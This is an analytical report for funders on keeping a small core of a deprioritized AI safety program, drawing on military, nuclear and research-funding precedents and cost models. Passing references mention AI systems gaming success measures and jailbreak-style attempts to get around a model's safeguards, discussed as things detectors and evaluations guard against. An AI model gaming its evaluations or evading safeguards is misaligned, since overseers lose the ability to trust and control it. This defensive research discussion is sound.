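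Programs can also close without anyone changing their mind about timelines. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to solve the alignment problem in four years, but disbanded it in 2024, less than a year later, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to products. The likely lesson for outside funders is that a program inside a company can fall below its minimum viable scale even when the company has plenty of money.

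These two cases can't show whether either decision was right. No one can know what ARIA's organization would have built in 2026 or what the theorists would have proved with two more years together, and neither closure has a similar program that stayed open for comparison. ARIA's account comes from people who had just made the decision and were about to spend the money on something else. ARIA's result also looks good partly because the selection had a natural stopping point, which funders rarely get once a team is at work.

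Neither decision would be easy to reverse. ARIA allowed about nine months between opening its first call and the start of the research. If it reversed its decision at the beginning of 2027, a new organization could start work around October, three months before the whole program ends. MIRI could fund theory again at any time, but it would have to persuade researchers to return to an institution that had already given up on their work.

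## What happened in other fields that were cut to a small core or to nothing?

Neither ARIA nor MIRI has tried to rebuild what it gave up, so evidence about rebuilding has to come from older fields. Much of the best evidence is military, because auditors investigate when submarines or warheads are delivered late.

### Submarine designers

From the 1950s until the mid-2000s, the US Navy always had a new nuclear submarine to design. Then work on the Virginia class wound down, and the Navy didn't expect to start another design until about 2014. In 2007 RAND, a nonprofit research organization, advised it on how many designers and engineers to keep in the meantime. The cheapest option was to keep 800 more than other work required if the Electric Boat shipyard designed the next submarine, or 1,050 more if Newport News did.

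RAND got these figures from a simulation of each yard's workforce. RAND assumed that the next design would need about as much work as the Virginia class, or 35 million hours over 15 years. A yard that keeps no extra staff during the gap saves on salaries, but it pays to dismiss people and then to hire and train their replacements. The new hires work slowly at first, so the design takes longer, and the delay adds work. RAND ran the simulation with different numbers of people kept through the gap to find which number gave the lowest total labor cost.

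If Electric Boat kept no extra staff, the design would take about three years longer. Keeping 800 people would prevent the delay and cut the total cost by about 10%, even after counting their pay during the gap. At Newport News, the saving would be 36%.

Electric Boat's core of 800 would not be small, at about two-thirds of the average workforce needed for the design. Thirty-five million hours is about 17,500 years of full-time work, or an average of nearly 1,200 people over 15 years, though the design would need more people at its peak.

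The estimates are fairly rough. If the next design needed 30% more or less work than the Virginia class, the best number of staff for Electric Boat to keep could be anywhere from 550 to 1,000. Delaying the start to 2018 left that range unchanged but raised the saving to about 30%. The yards supplied much of the data and stood to gain if the Navy paid them to keep staff.

RAND also assumed there would be a next submarine. Suppose that keeping the core costs 20% as much as designing the submarine without it. The Navy loses that money if it never orders the submarine. With Electric Boat's net saving of 10%, the core is worth keeping only if the chance of a new design is above 67%. With Newport News's net saving of 36%, the chance only needs to be above 36%.

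The core needs particular skills as well as enough people. RAND sorted the work into 16 categories and wanted the core to include people from each category who could train newcomers. About a tenth of the technical skills take ten years to learn on the job. Most of Electric Boat's engineering support staff were over 50, so some would retire during the gap even if the yard dismissed nobody.

People also lose skills without real work. RAND considered having the core update the Virginia class or design submarines that nobody would build, but doubted that this would retain people and their skills as well as designing a new class would. It preferred to avoid the gap by starting the next design in 2009 and spreading it over 20 years. That would save another 17% at Electric Boat and 22% at Newport News, but the design might be out of date before the first boat sailed. The Navy began work on parts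 of its next missile submarine, jointly with Britain, before 2010, so the actual cost of doing nothing is unknown.

Britain had already allowed a gap between the end of its Vanguard program in the late 1980s and the start of the Astute program in 1992. It did little to keep its designers during the gap, and the Ministry of Defence let its own design expertise disappear as it moved responsibility to private companies. By 2005 Astute was three years late and almost $2 billion over budget. At one point the builders had to stop and wait for the detailed design. The shipbuilder, BAE Systems, eventually brought in experienced people from Electric Boat, so Britain recovered partly by using expertise that another country had kept. The first boat entered service in 2010.

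The lost expertise was one of several causes. In a later review of the program, RAND concluded that both the ministry and the companies had greatly underestimated the effect of the gap. But at the same time, the ministry had changed how it bought submarines, and nobody has separated the two effects, so $2 billion is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of what the gap cost. *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) advised the ministry to keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen the next time demand fell.

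### How fast a factory forgets

RAND relied on the shipyards' own data to estimate how much productivity they would lose from a gap. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard measured such losses from production records for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984.

The 112th plane took about a sixth as much labor as the first. After that, the hours per plane rose, even though Lockheed kept building planes. Its output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year. A company that lays people off in a slump often can't get the same workers back when orders return, so it has to train new ones. Idle workers don't explain the rise, because labor per plane peaked in 1980, when output was high again.

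Benkard treats experience as a stock, *E*, that grows by one unit with each plane and shrinks by a fixed percentage each month. The labor needed for a plane is proportional to 1/*E*⁰·⁶³, so doubling the stock cuts labor by about 35%. Lockheed kept an estimated 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year. A model with no forgetting fits the first 112 planes well but can't explain the later rise in labor per plane.

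Lockheed never had a production break lasting several years, but the formula gives a rough idea of what one would do. The table compares closing a factory with running it at a tenth of its normal output, assuming the factory had long produced at a steady rate.

| Length of pause | Experience left, factory closed | Labor for the next plane | Experience left, a tenth of output | Labor for the next plane |
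|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 1.4 times normal | 65% | 1.3 times normal |
| 3 years | 23% | 2.5 times normal | 31% | 2.1 times normal |
| 5 years | 9% | 4.7 times normal | 18% | 3.0 times normal |

On these figures, keeping a small core makes little difference in a one-year pause, but after five years it reduces the labor needed for the next plane by more than a third. Some of the lost efficiency would also return quickly, since one year at full output after a three-year closure would bring labor down from 2.5 to 1.5 times normal.

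A real closure could cause more forgetting than Lockheed experienced, because everybody leaves at once. It could also cause less, because Lockheed's union contract let senior workers take junior workers' jobs, so one vacancy could make as many as ten people change positions. Earlier studies of wartime ships and service franchises nevertheless found even faster forgetting than at Lockheed. In a case that points the other way, Lockheed moved production of a naval patrol aircraft twice. The move in the middle of a production run was a disaster, but the one between two runs did little harm.

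Keeping workers on similar work preserves only part of their experience. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011, about 70% of its experience carried over, even though it built both versions in the same plants. The first new plane needed about 25% more labor than an old one would have. A core that does related work may therefore lose more experience than one would expect from its headcount.

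These percentages don't apply directly to research, because researchers repeat the same task much less often than factory workers do. Skill at running experiments might fade in a similar way, but a published proof remains valid after its author leaves.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Publication preserves only what people manage to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that much of what weapons designers know is tacit, meaning it exists in their skill and judgment rather than in words, equations or diagrams. They argue that if all design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them rather than just copy them.

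Their evidence comes from designers' recollections and from the history of how the weapons were developed and spread. The physicists of the Manhattan Project first thought the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. According to The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

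Later programs weren't quick either, even with help. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it didn't test a copy until 1949. Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This is only weak evidence that tacit knowledge matters, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

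When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories kept a large, well-funded core. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied them, describes how the laboratories tried to train new scientists with simulations and decades-old test data. Even replacing an epoxy in an aging weapon could frighten a design team, because nobody could be sure the weapon would still work. People can therefore stay employed in a field and still lose confidence in skills they can no longer test.

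Fogbank, a classified material used in some American warheads, is a case where hardly any core remained. The government stopped making it in the early 1990s and dismantled the factory. In 2000 it began a program to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead that needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. A pilot plant remained, but it could make only small amounts for tests.

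The agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), saw the danger and planned to relearn the process in the pilot plant while it built a new factory. It also planned to consider a substitute that was easier to make. But after 2003 it moved the pilot plant's money to other weapons, and it resumed the work only in 2004, on a smaller scale than planned. It dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

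The new factory opened about a year late, after a dispute about which safety rules applied. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years, so the site had lost practice at building factories as well as at making Fogbank. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

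GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, not including the new factory. The National Nuclear Security Administration spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby. It says it was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, about eight years after it decided to resume production.

NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. It said in its reply, which appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), that retirements had complicated the work but that any new production line for such a material would have been difficult. The Center blamed bad management rather than missing expertise. GAO's timeline partly supports the Center's view, because the factory opened a year late and the warhead was also a year late. Supporters of new warheads had a reason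 to exaggerate the loss. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, they used the story of lost knowledge to argue that refurbishing old warheads wouldn't work in the long run.

Los Alamos published its own account of the Fogbank problem in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that most of the original personnel were no longer available, so their successors reconstructed the process from old records. The finished product needed an impurity that had been present in the original raw material but that modern purification removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have told anyone about it even if the agency had kept them on. Keeping a small production line running with the same ingredients would have preserved the recipe better than retaining experts.

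Even so, closing the factory may have been reasonable. Nobody foresaw the W76 program when production ended, and $69 million would have paid for only about $7 million a year of upkeep over a decade. That sum was also less than 3% of the $2.7 billion that the agency estimated in 2006 for the whole W76 program. This comparison lacks a figure for the cost of the new factory, which the agency might have avoided by keeping the old one.

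*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) asks how a country that gave up nuclear weapons could make it hard to return to them. Losing tacit knowledge is only one part of the answer, alongside losing materials and institutions. Fogbank fits this view, since the missing factory and the argument over safety rules caused much of the delay.

### A small core that later grew

By the early 2000s most machine learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a program for people who still believed in them. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto led it, and its members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Accounts of the program usually put its cost at less than half a million dollars a year.

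CIFAR spent the money largely on bringing together a small, invited group that also included neuroscientists, psychologists and physicists. Universities already paid the members' salaries, so unlike MIRI's former theorists, the members didn't need a new employer. CIFAR could therefore keep a research community together for about the cost of two or three engineers. The field's methods were already preserved in published papers, but it had lost students and the attention of other researchers, which were harder to replace.

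CIFAR's 2004 program was partly a restart. An earlier CIFAR program on artificial intelligence helped bring Hinton to Canada in 1987, but the institute ended it in the 1990s. The 2004 program cost little because the researchers still held their university posts.

In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train neural networks with many layers by preparing one layer at a time, which revived some interest in them. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Companies then began hiring neural network researchers in large numbers. The program had taken eight years to reach this point and had cost less than $4 million in total.

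It is unclear how much of this growth CIFAR caused. The 2012 network was a larger version of a design that LeCun had worked on since the late 1980s, and it didn't use the layer-by-layer method of 2006. It succeeded mainly because it had far more data and ran on graphics chips, both of which other people supplied for their own reasons. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had kept working on neural networks outside the CIFAR program, and by 2011 it had won image recognition contests with similar networks on similar chips.

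The breakthrough would therefore probably have come without CIFAR, perhaps a year or two later. The program may still have mattered because its members trained many of the people whom companies hired after 2012, and some of those people might have chosen a more fashionable subject if their supervisors had been more isolated. Its effect is hard to measure because there was no similar group without support to compare it with. But the program was so cheap that it could have been a good investment even if it brought the field's revival forward by only a few months.

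### A funder leaves nuclear security

In 2020 the MacArthur Foundation, the largest philanthropic funder of work to prevent nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons, withdrew from the field. By one estimate, annual philanthropic funding fell from $50 million to $30 million. Governments spend much more on nuclear security, but they are unlikely to pay for lobbying or for criticism of their own policies.

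The remaining $30 million kept many organizations open, so the field did not shut down entirely. The cut hurt people who had spent decades in the field and could no longer count on finding jobs there. Nobody seems to have counted how many left.

Other donors tried to fill the gap. The Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, intended to give about $10 million a year, and Longview Philanthropy hired an experienced grantmaker to run a nuclear program. Then FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy chose to concentrate on AI safety and biosecurity, and Longview had about $500,000 to give in 2023, or 2.5% of what the field had lost. Three years after MacArthur's decision, restoring the old level of funding would still have cost about $20 million a year.

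Meanwhile, the work had become more important. There were credible reports that Russia considered using nuclear weapons in Ukraine in autumn 2022, and China was rapidly expanding its arsenal.

MacArthur's decision to leave the field is weaker evidence about the value of the work than it seems. In its last years there, the foundation made a large bet on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The timing was bad because the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. An outside evaluation also found no clear path from the strategy to its goals. The evaluators warned readers not to apply this verdict to the rest of the field, but people often did. Someone familiar with the decision attributed the exit mainly to internal politics and changing priorities.

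Experts mostly told prospective donors that the gap was a great opportunity, but many of these experts worked for organizations that would receive the money. A minority thought the exit might help by making room for new ideas. Both views could be right, since a field can lose experienced people and also become more open to change. But new ideas also need funding, and by 2023 there was very little.

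### What recurs, and which cores people forget

| Case | What was kept | What was lost | Time to rebuild | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine design | Shipyards and some of their designers | The ministry's design staff, and recent practice | 18 years from the start of Astute to the first boat in service | Almost $2 billion over budget by 2005, only partly because of the gap |
| Fogbank | A few records and a pilot plant | The factory and nearly all experienced staff | About 8 years | $69 million, plus a new factory |
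| Neural networks | A small group of professors | Students and attention | 8 years | Less than $4 million, plus the universities' costs |
| Nuclear security | $30 million a year from other donors | $20 million a year and an unknown number of people | Not rebuilt by 2023 | About $20 million a year to restore the old budget |

An adequate core ranged from hundreds of submarine designers to the cost of some meetings. The difference probably depends mainly on whether anyone else had a use for the same people. Only a navy needs someone who can make a submarine quiet, whereas a university will employ a professor whose research is out of fashion. RAND found the same difference among the submarine yards' suppliers. Three-quarters of those that answered its survey got less than half their revenue from submarines, so most of them could survive a gap without help.

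A core was also much more useful when it had real work. CIFAR's members kept training networks and publishing, but the Fogbank pilot plant did little good while it had no money to run. RAND's cheapest plan for submarines was to start the next design early, so that nobody would be kept on without work.

In both military cases, the people in charge underestimated how long rebuilding would take. They had succeeded before and expected to succeed again. But general abilities, such as supervising a contractor or opening a factory, had weakened along with the specialist ones, and were easier to overlook because nobody considered them part of the program.

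These cases probably make small cores look better than they are. Auditors investigated Fogbank because the government needed it again, and closed factories that nobody misses don't get such reports. CIFAR's program is famous because neural networks succeeded. The institute has supported about a dozen programs at a time, and few people outside their fields could name another. Some small groups keep an idea alive for decades without result. Believers in cold fusion, a supposed way to get nuclear energy at room temperature, have kept working on it since 1989. Google paid about 30 researchers to look again, and in 2019 those researchers reported that they had found no evidence of it.

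Remembering only the successes can make small cores look much cheaper than they are. Suppose funders keep cores in twenty fields at $500,000 a year each for ten years, and two of the fields revive. People will remember two successes that cost $5 million each, but the funders will have spent $100 million, or $50 million for each revival. CIFAR's example also suggests that some revivals would have happened anyway.

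There is also a bias in the other direction, because if a field closes, there may be nobody left to notice that its ideas would have been useful thirty years later. Such losses are probably rarer where the main results are in print, as they were for neural networks, than where the results depended on an impurity nobody knew about.

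## How much of a deprioritized AI safety program should be kept, and in what form?

A funder should keep a deprioritized program's core capacity if keeping it over the expected wait costs less than it is likely to save. The expected saving is the probability that the funder will want to expand the program again, multiplied by the restart cost and delay that the core would avoid.

Suppose keeping a core costs $0.5 million a year and the funder expects to wait four years, for a total of $2 million. If the funder then wants the program back, having kept the core avoids a $4 million restart cost and two years of delay. Avoiding each year of delay is worth $3 million to the funder, so the total saving is $10 million. Keeping the core is worthwhile if the chance of re-expansion is above 20%. At 30%, the expected saving is $3 million, $1 million more than the core costs.

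This assumes that the core is as useful in the fourth year as in the first. If it loses a fifth of its usefulness each year, only 41% remains after four years, the expected saving at 30% falls to $1.2 million, and closing the program completely is better. With a two-year wait, the same core would cost $1 million and save $1.9 million on average. With a three-year wait, the cost and the saving are almost equal. So at 30%, a core that decays this fast is worth starting only if the funder expects to know within about three years whether it wants the program back.

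The probability of re-expansion is hard to estimate, but a funder can calculate an upper limit from its current forecast. Suppose it gives long timelines a 20% chance and would restart a closed program only if that estimate reached 70%. If the funder is well calibrated, its future estimates should average 20%, so the chance of ever reaching 70% is at most 20/70, or 29%. If keeping a core of the program makes expansion nearly free, the funder might expand at 40%, which raises the limit to 50%. A core therefore makes re-expansion more likely as well as cheaper. If the estimate reaches 40% but never 70%, however, the core saves less than the full restart cost, because the funder would not have restarted a closed program.

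### Nothing, a core or the whole program

A core has its own minimum scale. A theorist offered half a salary takes another job, so the program loses all of their work. The funder may therefore have only three options: close the program, keep a core, or keep the whole program running.

Suppose that keeping the whole program open costs $1 million a year, after subtracting the value of its research, and that the program loses none of its usefulness. Over four years, this costs $4 million. Closing the program costs nothing now but loses $10 million if the funder later wants it back. Keeping only the core costs $2 million plus whatever part of the $10 million it fails to save.

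| Usefulness the core loses each year | Close if the chance of re-expansion is | Keep a core if it is | Keep the whole program if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 20% | Above 20% | Never |
| 10% | Below 30% | 30 to 58% | Above 58% |
| 20% | Below 40% | Never | Above 40% |

Keeping a core is never the best choice if it decays by a fifth each year. A funder who is considering a core as a compromise should therefore check how fast it would decay before comparing budgets.

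At AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program in which newcomers join research projects, the funding gap between a core program and a full one was small. When money ran short before its tenth edition, the camp warned donors that a program is hard to restart once its organizers move on. A year later, Remmelt Ellen made the same case in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* and offered donors several levels of funding. For $15,000, he and his fellow organizer would support ten projects and stay available instead of taking other jobs. For $40,000, they would run a full edition with 25 projects.

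Both budgets seem to rely on about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, so the true costs were roughly $36,000 and $61,000. The core would have cost almost 60% as much as the full edition while supporting 40% as many projects, because two people's living costs made up most of each budget. Donors gave $45,115, and AI Safety Camp scheduled the full edition for January to April 2026.

Ellen claims that restarting the camp would cost more than keeping it running, but he doesn't estimate either cost over several years. Manifund's *10th edition of AI Safety Camp* budgets $7,000 a month for each organizer. At that rate, it would cost $84,000 for two new people to rebuild the camp over six months. Spending $36,000 to keep the core for a year would then save money on average if the chance of re-expansion were above 43%. Counting the value of the ten projects the core would support in the meantime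 would lower that threshold.

The camp has recovered from lean years before. Ellen thinks the third and fourth editions, which ran on very little money, were the worst, though he was also burned out during one and the pandemic disrupted the other. In 2021 the camp received $120,000 from two funders. Repeated shortages may still wear down a core team. One of the three organizers took a break before the eleventh edition, and a donor wondered whether organizers were leaving because the camp lacked money while funders held back because it lacked organizers. By early 2026, Ellen was asking for at least $20,000 to keep the camp running (*12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*).

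AFFINE, a program that trains people to think about the theory of AI alignment, published its own estimate of an impact function. In Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, its organizers scored each budget by how much of the full program's value it would provide:

| Budget | What it pays for | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | One organizer keeps working on the plan | 6% |
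| $130,000 | Not specified | 9% |
| $180,000 | A month-long seminar for about 35 people | 44% |
| $240,000 | The seminar and a minimal year-long fellowship | 70% |
| $1.6 million | The seminar and a full fellowship for about ten people | 100% |

Cutting the budget from $180,000 to $130,000 would remove four-fifths of the value. Between those two budgets, each extra $10,000 adds seven percentage points, but above $240,000 it adds only about 0.2 points. The organizers were guessing, and they had a reason to make the tiers they hoped to reach look good. When a reader questioned the 70% figure, one of them said it was based on three to seven fellows living very cheaply and conceded that the curve probably overestimated what a tight budget could do.

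### What a funder can keep

The forms of core capacity below are ordered from cheapest to most expensive. The costs and speeds are rough guesses because nobody has measured them for AI safety programs.

| Form | Rough cost | What it preserves | How it decays | How quickly it allows growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written agendas and negative results | A few weeks' pay, once | Open questions, dead ends and tests | Newer work makes the questions obsolete | A new team may need a year or more |
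| Code and data | A few weeks' pay each year | Methods that other people can run | New models and software stop working with it | Months, if someone still understands it |
| A legal shell | A few thousand dollars a year | The ability to receive grants and hire | Hardly at all while someone files the paperwork | Saves a few months of setup |
| One or two senior researchers | $0.2 million to $0.5 million a year | Judgment, contacts and the ability to train others | Suddenly, when one leaves | A few new people a year at first |
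| A few trainees each year | $50,000 to $100,000 each a year | A supply of future staff | Trainees take jobs elsewhere | One to two years |
| A working team | $1 million a year or more | Shared methods and habits of working together | Slowly, if it has real work | Months |

The cheap forms work best when combined with people. A legal shell, for example, can pay researchers only if someone gives it money. According to a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, supporters of the former Agent Foundations team set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied for a grant on behalf of several researchers. AFFINE received relatively little, and the researchers still expected to apply for funding separately.

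The name returned in 2026 with the month-long seminar, after a private donor agreed to fund it. *AFFINE*, the organizers' retrospective, reports thirty participants and lists Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI's theory team, and Vanessa Kosoy among the mentors. So theorists without a shared institution could still teach newcomers two years after the team ended.

A core of two senior researchers is much safer than a core of one. If each has a 15% chance of leaving every year, a single researcher has a 52% chance of still being there after four years. With two, the chance that at least one remains is 77%, assuming one departure doesn't prompt the other.

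The number of senior researchers also limits how quickly the program can grow. If each trains two people at a time, training takes two years, and everyone stays to train others, a core of two becomes six people after two years and eighteen after four. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd suggests that researchers who connect exploratory theory with experiments ideally need 12 to 24 months of development, while the main MATS program lasted ten weeks. The AFFINE seminar tried to make up for a shortage of mentors with an app in which participants marked the topics they could explain to one another. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, but nobody has tested whether they can do the research.

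A small training program can be selective even in a narrow field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35% more than the year before, for a program that took 14 people. Universities train the fellows for several years, so the funder doesn't have to run a school. But if the field has no jobs for them afterward, their training mostly benefits other fields.

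The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems and other worst-case outcomes, kept a working team through 2025, although its executive director stepped down in January and its new research director left in August. It maintained essential functions such as its summer fellowship but reduced its other work on building a community of researchers. For 2026 it planned to hire a coordinator for that work and one to three more empirical researchers. It was asking for $400,000, partly to maintain its target of twelve months' reserves. The fellowship had already supplied one new researcher, so the center could begin to rebuild with people it had trained.

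### A theory program and a compute-heavy program

The doctoral program in the $10 million example needs at least $4.5 million a year. A core of two senior theorists might cost $0.4 million, plus $0.1 million for travel and an annual meeting. They could keep a list of open problems, with notes on failed approaches, and supervise a few university-funded students. This would preserve research judgment and some of the teaching, but eighteen people after four years is still a slow recovery. If the funder thinks it may need the full program within two years of changing its mind, it should also pay for trainees while the program is deprioritized.

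A meeting is a cheap addition because it also serves people outside the core. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency, the third in a series, to be held at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026 with room for about 35 people. Researchers who work alone for the rest of the year can at least use such a meeting to learn which of their colleagues' ideas have failed.

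A compute-heavy program needs a different core, as Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders shows. These tools break down the activity inside a language model into many features, each ideally corresponding to a concept people can understand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the tools could help detect harmful requests, including those that used new tricks to get around a model's safeguards. Detectors built on a few of these features did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity. Other groups had also reported disappointing results, so the team decided to explore other research, "at least for the short term".

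Besides a written account, the team released a new set of sparse autoencoders in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 family of open models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) explains that the team had deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders but hoped that other researchers would find these tools useful. The release covers every layer of ten models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Anyone can now study these models without paying to train the tools.

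Such a core goes out of date as new models replace the ones it was built for. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, covered the previous Gemma family, and by the end of 2025 there were already plans to replace it with the new version in a training course. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the update posed greater engineering challenges than the first release, partly because some of the new tools cover several layers at once and need more computing and memory.

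A funder of similar work should probably keep the training code, the negative results and some time from an engineer who has run the code at full scale. It can rent computers when it needs them. Retraining the tools for every new family of models is worth the money only if people are using the tools. DeepMind's researchers moved to other projects at the same company and could move back, but an outside funder that closes an independent team would probably lose the team's engineers.

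### Could AI systems finish the research?

Even a funder who is nearly certain that timelines are short might keep a theory core if AI systems could continue its work. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that even a very incomplete line of research can give future AI systems a direction to pursue. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about which directions are promising. The argument applies most to agent foundations, because research on today's models is more likely to be useful in the short term anyway.

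Under this argument, a program could re-expand without hiring people. The probability in the rule becomes the chance that capable AI researchers arrive in time, that people can trust their work, and that somebody gives them enough computing power to pursue this particular theory. If those chances are 80%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the ones before, the combined chance is about 10%, half the break-even chance for the core in the first example. But if the AI researchers arrive after two years instead of four, the core costs only $1 million, and the break-even chance also falls to 10%. The decision could therefore go either way on plausible numbers.

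A critic in the discussion thinks short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Working on theory also takes time away from testing current models and from policy. The theory might be wrong, in which case passing it on could entrench bad ideas. The critic also suspects motivated reasoning, because the argument gives theorists a reason to continue their current work.

If the critic's factor of ten is right, a small core may still be justified. Under logarithmic returns, a program's best budget is proportional to its value, as long as the value of money elsewhere stays the same. A program that deserved $5 million would then deserve $0.5 million, which is far too little for the doctoral program but about enough to pay for two senior theorists and a meeting. The critic's worry about bad ideas is harder to address by cutting the budget. The funder could pay a skeptical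 outsider to review the agenda and attach the objections to it, so that anyone who gives the agenda to an AI system also includes the objections.

Commenters also discussed who would direct the AI researchers. One expects the leaders of AI companies to decide, and therefore thinks theorists should work on their credibility with those companies. Another replied that outsiders can already use nearly the best public models for their own research, and that this can continue as long as one leading company keeps selling access. Others doubted that it will last, because companies may keep their strongest models for themselves or sell them only to a few large customers. They added that if progress accelerates, a model that is 90 days old could be far behind.

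Theory also seems harder to hand over to AIs than experimental work. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* compares research directions on criteria that include how easily many agents can work on them at once, how well they divide into short tasks, and how easily AI company staff can see their promise. Agent foundations often has one central problem that researchers must solve before they can move on. According to the essay, companies would be unlikely to give all their automated researchers to infra-Bayesianism, an unusual mathematical theory of learning and decisions, even if it turned out to be the best approach.

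A core can prepare for this handover. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, by a member of Apollo Research, recommends writing well-defined project proposals and measures of success that an AI would find hard to game. This suits work that divides into many separate projects but, according to the essay, may not suit very sequential research. The organizers of *AFFINE* expect AI to remain better at solving clearly stated problems than at finding the right problem to state, and they think progress will come to depend on people who understand the alignment problem well enough to find it.

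Somebody also has to judge the results. *Can we safely automate alignment research* discusses how evaluation could fail even when the AI isn't working against people, and distinguishes checking a piece of research from checking the process that produced it. Keeping only a folder of unfinished papers would leave nobody to do either. If the main reason to keep a core is that AI may continue the work, the funder should therefore favor one or two experienced researchers who write clearly and can check proofs over trainees who may not be ready in time. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* similarly asks people who study the problems that would remain after alignment to defend direct research against alternatives, such as first building human-level AI assistants and using them to solve the problems. A theory core could do this by naming a result that people can obtain now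 and that would improve an AI's later work on the problem.

### Finding a host

A core of two people can hardly justify its own administration, so it usually needs a host institution. A university suits theorists because it already employs people to teach and supervise, and it won't close because a forecast changed. But it may expect them to teach unrelated courses or publish in established journals. An AI company can offer engineers and computing power, but it decides when work on the deprioritized program resumes. A fellowship can bring in new people every year without promising them permanent jobs.

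Government funds can help too. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total support, has awarded its first 60 grants. A fund that supports many research groups could include a small theory core without creating an institution for it.

A host's priorities may shift away from the work it agreed to keep. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, supports basic research that might matter if advanced AI arrives later than people expect. Kidd gave it $25,000 partly because larger funders had moved away from such work, but he worried that PIBBSS itself was turning toward mainstream studies of how models work. Nora Ammann, who had led PIBBSS until that June, replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with the results of its first two years. She had seen promising theories come to nothing because nobody tested them against real systems. Lucas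 Teixeira, its research director, also preferred work that could be tested quickly, but he thought that now that MIRI had changed direction, PIBBSS might host some research that didn't fit this preference.

A core may decay in the way Ammann worries about. Two theorists who never test their ideas may spend four years building on a mistake, while the funder sees only that they are still busy. The host can reduce this risk by having them regularly present their work to people who run experiments.

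Hosts and funds also close. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the Meridian Institute, which initially managed a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, announced in June 2025 that it would wind down. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund, which provided $85,000 of the funding AI Safety Camp received in 2021, with a Transformative AI Fund. To protect a core, a funder can attach the grant to the researchers instead of the host and arrange in advance for a second host to take them if needed.

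### Signals for expanding again

A funder that keeps a core should write down what would make it expand the program before it has results it might want to explain away. The Center on Long-Term Risk does something similar for its own proposals by trying to identify which developments would show that it is time to act on them. For a theory program, the funder might expand if its probability of long timelines stays above a chosen threshold for two quarters in a row. Requiring two quarters would filter out some of the forecast changes that soon reverse.

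AI systems' progress at doing research could be a second signal. Every few months, the core's researchers could give the best available AI system one of their open problems and have an outside mathematician check the answer. If the system makes real progress on, say, two problems in a row, the funder could pay for computing before hiring anyone.

A failed experiment can also supply a signal for reopening research. Smith and colleagues point out that a task on which sparse autoencoders do badly can measure later progress, so a funder could agree to reopen that work if a new version beats linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, doubts that this test is fair, because he thinks even a perfect breakdown of a model's activity might not make a better detector. He would rather test whether the tools can remove an unwanted behavior from a model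 when nobody has data that isolates the behavior. In an earlier test of this kind, simply deleting gendered words also worked well, so a useful signal would need a harder case. People who disagree about a program's value should agree on the test before the funder closes the program, because afterward each side can dismiss a result it doesn't like.

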